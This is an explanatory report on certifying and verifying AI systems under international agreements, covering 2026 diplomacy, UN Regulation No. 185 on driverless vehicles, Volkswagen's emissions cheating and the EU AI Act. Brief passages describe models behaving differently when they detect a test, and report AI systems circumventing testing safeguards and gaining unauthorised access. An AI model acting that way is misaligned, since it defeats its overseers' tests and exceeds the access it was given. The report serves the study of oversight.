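# Certifying AI systems under international agreements: verification, enforcement and systems outside the certificate

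## What it means to certify an AI system and to verify a treaty

Certification is a formal finding by an authorized body that something meets a stated standard. Governments certify aircraft, medicines and lifts. An international agreement could do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). States would agree on a standard, and the agreement would restrict or forbid the use of any AI system that did not pass. The systems that hold a valid certificate at a given moment make up the certified set.

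As of December 2026, no treaty provides for certifying frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Narrower regimes exist, such as UN Regulation No. 185 on the approval of driverless vehicles, and researchers have drafted wider ones. Anyone who designs such a regime has to decide early on exactly what to certify.

### What a certificate can cover

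A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it. To turn the model into a product, a developer runs the weights on suitable chips (a step called inference), writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to tools such as a web browser or a company's email, and usually adds filters that block some requests. Together, these parts make up the AI system. The developer, in turn, is subject to a state's laws. A treaty could certify the weights, the system, the developer or the state.

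Bread inspection offers a parallel. An inspector can approve a sack of flour, a loaf, a bakery, or a national food authority, and each approval leaves its own gap. Clean flour can go into a contaminated loaf. A buyer can learn little from a test of Monday's loaf about the recipe the baker adopts on Thursday. A well-run bakery can still produce a bad batch. And a country that relies on another country's food authority when it imports bread has to trust that the authority knows about every bakery on its territory, including any run from a private home.

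An inspector with access to a model's weights can tell exactly whether they are the approved ones, which is a great advantage for a treaty. A standard calculation turns the weights file into a short digital fingerprint, which changes if a single number in the file changes. But the same weights can be used to help with homework in one product and, with other instructions and a connection to the right tools, to probe computer networks in another. A certificate for the weights alone would cover both uses. It would also lapse after even a brief round of further training, because that produces a new file.

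Certifying the whole system comes closer to what people worry about, but a developer can rewrite the system's instructions or add a tool in an afternoon, and someone then has to decide whether the certificate is still valid. Certifying the developer avoids that problem, since a finding about a company's testing, security and incident handling can extend to models it has not built yet and to models it uses only in-house. The evidence is less direct, though, because a careful company can still produce a dangerous model.

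When a certificate covers a state, national authorities do most of the work. The treaty body assesses governments, of which there are fewer than two hundred, and leaves the products to them. Its findings are only as reliable as each government's knowledge of the AI systems running on its territory and its willingness to report them. Willingness matters more for AI than for a product like bread, because a government may itself be using a system it wants to hide.

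### Certification, verification and enforcement

In this report, as in arms control, "verification" means the process by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. People often use the word more loosely, for any kind of testing. A state can hold a sound certificate for a model that passed every laboratory test and still break the treaty by running a different model in its data centres.

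Verification can also work without certificates. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a commentary from September 2026, gives the example of an agreement that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a new model. Inspectors would have to establish how much computing took place, which is hard, but nobody would have to decide whether a model is safe. The commentary argues that restraint has to be collective because competition puts any laboratory or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage. It argues for verification because a signatory that cannot check on the others has reason to assume they are cheating and to cheat too. Negotiators faced the same problem in Cold War arms control, and nuclear inspectors still work on a version of it.

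A verifying country with its own frontier laboratories could go easy on them, or use inspections to learn a rival's methods. The Lowy Institute commentary therefore proposes Australia, which has no frontier models and already hosts 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test ban treaty. It concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust a US ally equally. Another difficulty is that a country without frontier laboratories has fewer people who understand how they work. Australia's AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, is an advisory body with no explicit verification mandate.

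Enforcement means the measures taken against a party in breach, which range from withdrawing a certificate to trade measures, sanctions and force. Withdrawing a certificate hurts only a party that wanted one. A company that sells to the public in many countries may need it badly, while a defence ministry that runs a model on its own servers may not need it at all. No penalty can be applied to a system that nobody has noticed.

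### Three questions for each case

The regimes and proposals in the following sections differ in almost everything, from the technology to the number of states involved, but three questions make them comparable.

1. **What is certified, and how?** The answer names the object (weights, system, developer or state), the standard, and the examiner, who may be a public authority, a private testing firm or the manufacturer itself.
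2. **What can the enforcing body see once a system is in use?** A test takes place over days or weeks, under conditions that the examiner chooses. Use goes on for months or years, often on servers that the examiner will never enter. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so good conduct under examination is weaker evidence than it would be for a brake or a drug.
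3. **What happens when a state uses a system that no one has certified?** Such a system may have failed its test, or its certificate may have expired, or its developer may never have applied. In those cases the authorities may at least know that it exists. An undeclared system, one that the state has kept from the verifying body, has to be found first.

A regime can be strong on one of these and offer almost nothing on another. Product regulation usually covers standards and examiners in detail and is based on the assumption that a state wants its own law obeyed, whereas arms control is based on the opposite assumption.

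### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Several of the diplomatic statements and meetings of 2026 referred to standards, independent evaluation and verification, but none created a certificate or an inspector for frontier AI.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of international AI governance at midyear. All 193 UN member states met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where a 40-member scientific panel presented its first report. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying that this would politicise its evidence. The Dialogue has a mandate for one more session, in New York in May 2027. In Shanghai the same month, July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

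The United States was moving towards voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly stated that it created no compulsory licence or permit. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for those 30 days beyond deciding whether a model falls within its scope. A developer therefore completes the process without any finding that its model is safe. In September President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement that, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), focused mainly on self-regulation.

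**The September Call.** On 21 September the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they made three requests:

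- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see to it that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could write standards and enable verification, and that would call governments together whenever a model crosses a capability threshold.

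The last request comes closest to a treaty body, but its wording is cautious. States would explore the idea. The institution would enable verification, which leaves open whether its own staff would inspect anything. It would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the signatories proposed no penalty.

The Call also lacked the signatures that would matter most. A day later the Dutch government published the text with 21 countries, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report, the US has roughly 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. By that measure, these two non-signatories have jurisdiction over about nine-tenths of the hardware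 that a verification body would most want to see. The Call remains open to other leaders.

On 23 September the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, briefed its members. The Council is especially important to enforcement because it can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council could hardly enforce an AI agreement against either of them.

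Six states, ten companies and four civil-society organisations signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were absent from this first list, though the declaration is open to new endorsements.

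The signatories undertook to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Certification lacks such a framework and would need one, since two countries can hardly accept each other's certificates if their tests measure different things. The signatories also committed to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. This is the strongest wording in any of the year's statements, but it depends wholly on national law. Where a government has set no binding standard, the companies have nothing to comply with, and the federal framework in the United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, is voluntary. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s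 Paris Call* (2026), the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, and the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks teeth.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. He suggested that countries begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's own call to action dealt largely with investment in the AI capacity of poorer countries. Such investment matters for oversight because a government with no evaluators or computing power of its own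 has to take other countries' certificates on trust.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said people trust because governments held their makers to account. The comparison is apt but limited, because those fields certify in different ways. Aviation authorities approve a design, then each aircraft, and license the pilot separately. Drug regulators approve a substance for particular uses and inspect the factory. In nuclear energy, national regulators license the plants while international inspectors keep account of the material. An inspector would therefore examine quite different things under a framework modelled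 on aviation than under one modelled on nuclear energy.

The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, have kept their AI talks separate from certification and treaty verification. They held their first dialogue on AI in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where Beijing uses "AI". In both texts, the dialogue's purpose is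 to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round due in November.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could make the two countries' tests more similar, which would be necessary if they were later to recognize each other's certificates, but it would not give either side a right to check what the other runs. Similarly, through the incident channel each government would learn only what the other chose to report. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*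 (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in the third week of November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they differed on a wider agreement. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and in the same interview he called the American lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) lists tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

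## The UN regulation that approves driverless vehicles

The 1958 Agreement, a UN treaty, lets governments accept one another's approvals of vehicles and vehicle parts. Its parties have written some 180 regulations under it, on subjects such as headlamps and child seats, and on 24 June 2026 they voted to add UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems. These systems are the hardware and software that together do all of the driving for part or all of a journey. The regulation is the closest thing yet to a treaty-based certificate for an AI system. It applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks UN vehicle rules. It does not cover driver-assistance features, which leave a person in charge.

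The treaty works through type approval, in which a government approves a product design and the approval covers every unit built to that design. An authority examines a handful of cars, and the factory may then build a million. The parties also promise to accept one another's certificates without retesting, which is called mutual recognition. A manufacturer therefore needs one approval when it might otherwise have needed dozens, and each importing country depends on the authority that the manufacturer chose.

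### When the regulation takes effect

Published dates for the regulation's entry into force differ by half a year. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put it "roughly one month" after the June vote, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave the same figure. CLEPA, the parts suppliers' association, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the negotiations, and the secretary of the UNECE working party that drafted the text told the news agency AFP that the date would be January 2027, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported.

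The formal notice to governments confirms the January date. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027. CTV News counts 62 parties, so at least 13 would have to object. More than half of the 62 voted in June, all in favour, so a block looks unlikely. A party can also accept the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it yet.

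As of December 2026, No. 185 is still legally a draft, and no authority has issued an approval under it. Its procedures can so far be judged only from their text and by comparison with older vehicle rules.

### From application to approval

A manufacturer first seeks approval from the authority of a country that applies the regulation. The application describes the system and its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive, such as motorways in dry weather or a few mapped districts of a single city. The approval authority can do the examination itself or use a technical service, a testing organisation that it has designated. An approval covers the system only within its domain, so a narrow domain makes the examination easier but leaves fewer conditions in which the car can drive itself.

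The examiners then audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, decides who is responsible for them, trains staff, and acts on what goes wrong. Part of the audit is a review of documents. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority checks that the company's safety policy sets out principles and objectives, acknowledges the inherent risks of automated driving over the whole life cycle, and describes how the company involves its staff in a safety culture. A company with poor safety practices could still write a good policy, but the audit matters because the manufacturer will produce nearly all the evidence the authority sees later, and the authority needs some reason to believe it.

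The next element is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car avoids pedestrians who step out from between parked vehicles at night. It would have to show how far away the sensors detect a person in the dark, how long the software takes to react, and how quickly the car stops on a wet road, and explain what happens when a sensor is dirty. An assessor can challenge any step in this argument more easily than a bare statement that the car passed.

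According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative presented the drafts to other governments in March and said that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes the parallel global text in the same way.

The evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary, no single method is enough. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a situation too dangerous to stage with real people, but its results are only as accurate as the simulated sensors, weather and road users, so a manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible. On a track, testers can check the simulation against a real car and a dummy pedestrian.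 Road trials expose the vehicle to situations that nobody thought to simulate.

The authority runs a sample of confirmatory tests, selected using the safety case, rather than repeating all this work. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let assessors choose situations inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it, and run some of the tests in simulation. If the system is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must analyse the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must also show before approval that it has dealt with the cause. The same guidance asks for test users who resemble the eventual customers, not only engineers. It does not require the laboratories involved to hold the usual international accreditation.

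All of this is used to judge whether the system meets the requirement that it must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the trade association for car manufacturers in the United States, objected to this wording in the parallel global text. It told the US regulator that the wording sets no baseline and no way of showing that a system has reached it, and that measuring human driving for this purpose is still a research problem. It also objected to a flat rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors get blocked, other people act unpredictably, and no car stops instantly. It would prefer a standard of no unreasonable risk throughout.

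The drafters have responded to the first objection by giving manufacturers flexibility. Under later draft guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarizes it, manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They may compare the system with a model driver or with statistics on real drivers, or argue from how the system behaves, and no approach is preferred in advance. Two companies can therefore meet the standard by different measures, and two authorities can disagree about whether either has done so, which is a weakness in a system built on mutual recognition.

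Some of the difficulty is unfinished drafting. In a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom listed requirements in No. 185 that have no assessment instructions, and assessment instructions for things the regulation does not require. Japan raised a deeper problem in October. A growing number of systems are end-to-end, which means a single AI model does everything from camera image to steering. Japan pointed out that outsiders have little insight into how such a model reaches a decision, that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. An assessor can check each step of the imaginary pedestrian argument above only if the system works in separate steps. Japan has proposed working through these issues first and amending the text afterwards.

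The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as the start of an evolving framework but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Why test miles cannot prove safety

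It is fair to ask why the authority does not simply let the car drive until everyone is satisfied. The arithmetic rules it out.

Suppose a system has the same small probability λ of causing a death in every mile it drives. The probability that it completes n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). To find how large λ could still be after n miles without a death, testers usually exclude any value that would have made that record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on λ is very nearly 3/n.

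By this formula, a million miles without a death shows only that the rate is below 3 deaths per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so the result would be compatible with a system about 270 times as deadly. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.1 per 100 million). Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and worked out that 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

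Even 275 million miles is an optimistic figure, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A system as safe as the average human driver has only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. A system twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. A single death raises the required distance above 430 million miles, even for an excellent system.

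The figure also applies to only one version of the software. If the manufacturer changes the driving model after 200 million miles, those miles were driven by a version that is no longer on sale. Engineers can argue, often correctly, that the change was small and most of the record still applies. But they are then relying on an argument about the design as well as on the mileage, and the safety case exists to set out such arguments.

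Commercial fleets can collect miles much faster than test fleets. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States by the end of 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would pass 275 million miles in under a year, though that total would mix several companies' software. Most of the statistical evidence arrives after approval, when passengers and passers-by are already exposed to the risk. This makes it more important for authorities to see how the vehicles perform in service than it would be for a seat belt.

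### Recognition by other states

Once the authority is satisfied, it issues the approval, and the manufacturer can sell the vehicle in the other countries that apply the regulation without further checks of its driving system. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities would also bind authorities that only receive a certificate. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative replied that it would bind only the authorities that grant certificates. A receiving country therefore need not have anyone who could assess an automated driving system. Australia is a party to the agreement but issues no type approvals.

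This is efficient and has worked well for headlamps. But a driving system, unlike a headlamp, has to obey different signs, priorities and police signals in each country, and the examiner in the country that grants the approval may know little about traffic law in the others. Governments have already met this problem with No. 157, an older regulation on automated lane-keeping. An April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to describe their testing and their handling of traffic rules for every territory where the system can be switched on. An authority would notify the receiving authorities at least 30 days before granting an approval, so that they could review the file and raise a dispute. The manufacturers' and suppliers' associations opposed compulsory notice but were willing to share the documents. For No. 185, the drafting group has listed a review of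 mutual recognition as future work.

The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have asked whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from any particular car. A software company could then sell one approved system to several carmakers. Authorities would avoid assessing the same software repeatedly, as GlobalAutoRegs reports from the British paper. But braking distance, sensor position and the driving software all affect one another, which makes it hard to divide the requirements between the system and the car. The supplier might also withhold information from the carmaker, and it would be unclear who is responsible for a crash. Certifying a general AI model separately from the products built on it would raise similar difficulties.

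### The companion rule for states that self-certify

The United States, Canada and China belong not to the 1958 Agreement but to a second treaty, the 1998 Agreement, whose members write global technical regulations and then bring them into national law in their own way. On the same day in June, 13 of its members voted to add the same requirements under that treaty, as what is now Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that a qualified majority can adopt a text under the 1958 Agreement, while the 1998 Agreement requires consensus among those voting. The more important difference is that the 1998 Agreement contains no mutual recognition and requires no government approval before sale.

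American vehicle safety law does not provide for such an approval either. A manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets the federal safety standards and puts it on sale, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test it later and order a recall. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains the agency's obligations under the 1998 Agreement. Each member is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of a new global regulation, and a member that concludes it cannot do so sends a written notice giving the reason.

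The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the vote but explained why much of the text would not fit US federal standards. Those standards have to be objective and measurable, so that a company can tell by itself whether it complies. Assessing a safety case means judging an argument, and when a company judges its own argument, nobody else checks it. The association suggested that the agency treat the documentation and reporting duties as ordinary regulation, separate from the safety standards. There is a precedent for partial adoption in a December 2024 rule, cited by the suppliers' association MEMA (2026), in which the United States adopted performance concepts from Global Technical Regulation No. 20 but kept self-certification.

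For now NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until July 2027. China, by contrast, has written a compulsory national standard with standardised test scenarios and more detailed provisions than the global text. The standard was awaiting approval when 王 (2026) reported on it in June in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. The EU, which belongs to both treaties, has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

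The requirements are thus nearly global, but a certificate from a German authority, for example, will have no automatic effect in the United States or China, where the large robotaxi fleets are. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would like some reciprocity one day, perhaps through a threshold assessment by NHTSA that other countries could choose to accept.

### What authorities see once the cars are on the road

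After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and report to the authority periodically and after particular events, the most serious of which are called critical occurrences. The draft definitions of reportable events, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation describes them, use thresholds such as an injury that needs medical attention or a vehicle that has to be towed. The association complained that a bandage from a pharmacy might count as medical attention, and that a modern car may need a tow truck because of one broken sensor. Such thresholds could indeed produce many trivial reports, but higher ones would leave out minor collisions, which are far more common than deaths and so reveal a change in performance much earlier.

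Near misses are more common still. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, measurements that might warn of danger before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the researchers used recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures distinguished crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These scores are high enough for the measures to be useful in monitoring a fleet. But the recordings came from ordinary motorists, and an automated system may get into danger in ways that people do not.

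Each vehicle must also have a data storage system that records safety-relevant information, such as when the automated system was switched on or off. Investigators can use this to determine whether a person or the automated system was driving before a crash. Under the draft guidance, the data may be stored in the car or elsewhere, but authorities must be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard. For an end-to-end system, investigators may be able to learn from these records what the car did but not why.

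Software updates are the hardest part, because a carmaker can send a new driving model to its whole fleet overnight, and the approval covers the design that the authority examined. An earlier regulation, No. 156, deals with software updates in general. The manufacturer must run an audited process for them, keep identification numbers for software that affects an approval, and make the first assessment, before the update, of whether a change affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must apply for an extension or a new approval. The EU has made No. 156 part of its approval of whole vehicles, in a regulation published on EUR-Lex.

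Governments are still arguing about how strict to be. At a meeting on AI in vehicles in October, the Netherlands submitted a presentation proposing an audited AI management system. It would cover training data, model development and changes, so authorities would not need to reapprove each updated model. Under any such scheme, the certificate would depend less on checks of the product and more on checks of the company. In a separate discussion summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the Dutch raised concerns about issuing approvals for vehicles already on the road, because one vehicle type could end up with several approvals and authorities could lose track of which applies to which car. One proposed answer is to keep "live" approvals for new vehicles and "legacy" approvals for those in service.

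An update can also spread a fault to every car at once, so thousands of cars could misread the same road sign on the same morning. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### Withdrawing an approval and challenging another state's

Only the authority that granted an approval can withdraw it. It may do so when newly built vehicles no longer match the approved type or when the manufacturer no longer meets the regulation's requirements. It must then inform the other countries that apply the regulation.

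Under Article 4 of the 1958 Agreement, another country that finds a problem has to go through the authority that approved the vehicle. Suppose Norwegian officials find that a car approved in Spain fails to stop for school buses. They notify the Spanish authority, which must ensure that the manufacturer brings the cars into compliance, withdraw the approval if necessary, and tell the other parties what it has done. Where road safety may be at risk, Norway can ban the sale and use of the car on its territory in the meantime, but it cannot cancel the Spanish certificate for other countries. If the two authorities interpret a requirement differently, they can ask the UN working party to consider the question. A dispute about the treaty itself goes to negotiation and then to arbitration, unless a party has opted out of the arbitration clause.

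UNECE has no inspectors of its own for this work, and it does not audit national authorities the way the UN's aviation agency audits states. The agreement also does not penalize a government that uses an uncertified system. A state that allows unapproved driverless cars on its own roads may be breaking its own law, but it is not breaching the agreement, and the other parties do not have to let those cars in. This is usually enough for cars, because carmakers want to export and an unsafe car mostly endangers people where it is driven.

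### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

Nearly everything an authority learns about an approved driving system will come from the company that built it. Regulators depended on carmakers in the same way for information about exhaust emissions, and Volkswagen exploited that for years.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hoped to show that diesel cars could be clean on the road. American models seemed the most promising because American limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, were tighter than European ones. The group hired engineers at West Virginia University, who tested a 2012 Volkswagen Jetta, a 2013 Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They connected a portable analyser to each car's exhaust pipe and drove the cars on motorways, in city traffic and in the hills of California. They also drove the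 Passat almost 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) found, however, that on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes. The sample was tiny, but the BMW's results showed that a diesel car could comply in real traffic, and the other two cars exceeded the limit by far more than measurement error could explain.

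Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software fix. California's regulator tested them again and found that the fix had achieved little. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted the cause in September 2015.

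The agency's notice of violation, dated 18 September 2015, describes how the deception worked. The engine software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a test on rollers, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a published schedule. The software ran the emission controls in full when it detected this pattern and cut them back on the road. Evaluation awareness can similarly lead AI models to behave differently in tests than in use, even if nobody programmed them to.

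The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015. Volkswagen soon put the worldwide number at about 11 million. All the designs had official approval, and official testers had followed the prescribed procedure correctly. Outsiders could expose the fraud because they could obtain the cars, attach an instrument and compare the reading with a published limit. Driverless cars are partly open to the same scrutiny, since anyone on the pavement can film one running a red light. But a researcher cannot measure a whole fleet's near misses that way, and the "competent and careful" standard sets no numerical limit to compare measurements with.

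The agencies' refusal to certify new models worked because Volkswagen wanted to keep selling cars in America. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to federal charges there and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. Europe had many more of the affected cars and weaker means of dealing with them. The European Commission (2016) proposed a new approval law within months of the scandal. The proposal's explanatory text referred to an earlier review that had called for market surveillance (checks on products after they go on sale) and clearer recall and safeguard procedures.

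A dispute between Germany and Italy showed how one state's challenge to another's approval can stall. In 2016, German testers reported that some Fiat diesel models appeared to reduce their emission controls after 22 minutes of driving. The official test lasts about 20 minutes. Italy, which had approved the cars, said they complied with the rules. Germany could not withdraw an Italian approval, so it asked the European Commission to mediate, and in May 2017 the Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy. Under an EU law that has applied since September 2020, the Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. The 1958 Agreement gives no international body any of these powers.

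## The EU AI Act and the assessment of frontier models

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a company that has shown that its AI system meets the Act's requirements may sell it in all 27 member states, and none of them may require another test before sale. Each country therefore relies on checks made elsewhere, as importing countries do under the 1958 Agreement on vehicles. Unlike that agreement, the Act has a central enforcer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can itself investigate some AI developers and fine them.

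High-risk AI systems must pass a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body shows that the system meets legal requirements. Frontier models, on which many companies build their systems, need no certificate. Their developers must instead assess and reduce the models' risks, and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises them.

### How a high-risk system qualifies

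A system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or how it is used. The first group includes AI with a safety function in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices and lifts. The second is drawn from eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, education, hiring, credit, policing and border control. For both groups, the maker must manage risks, use suitable training data, document the design, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible.

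The rules on who does the checking are in the European Commission's *Article 43*:

- In seven of the eight listed areas, the maker assesses its own system and no outside body takes part.
- In biometrics, the maker may do the same only if it has fully applied official European standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has authorised. It may choose any such body in the EU.
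- For products such as medical devices, the maker follows the existing approval procedure, and any notified body involved checks the AI requirements as well.

Self-assessment follows ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Annex VI*. The maker confirms that its quality management meets the Act's rules, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that it designed and monitors the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. So software that ranks job applicants can go on sale across Europe before anyone outside the company has examined it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

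An assessment result lapses when the maker or anyone else makes a substantial modification to the system. The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the maker of the hiring software planned from the start to retrain it every month on new applications, and documented the limits within which its performance might vary, the monthly versions need no new assessment. If the maker starts selling the software for deciding which employees to dismiss, the purpose has changed and the software needs a new assessment. The answer is less clear for the many products that run on a frontier model hosted and updated by another company, because an update could affect compliance without the product's maker having planned it or even noticed.

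A national authority that finds a dangerous system can restrict it at home and notify the other national authorities, which have three months to object. If one objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If the Commission upholds the restriction, every member state must act. In the dispute over Fiat's diesel cars, Germany had no comparable way to override Italy's approval.

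Governments can also use an unassessed system lawfully in some cases. A national authority may temporarily authorise one for exceptional reasons, such as public security, while the assessment is under way. In an emergency, the police may start using the system first and apply for authorisation afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard the results. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

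### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

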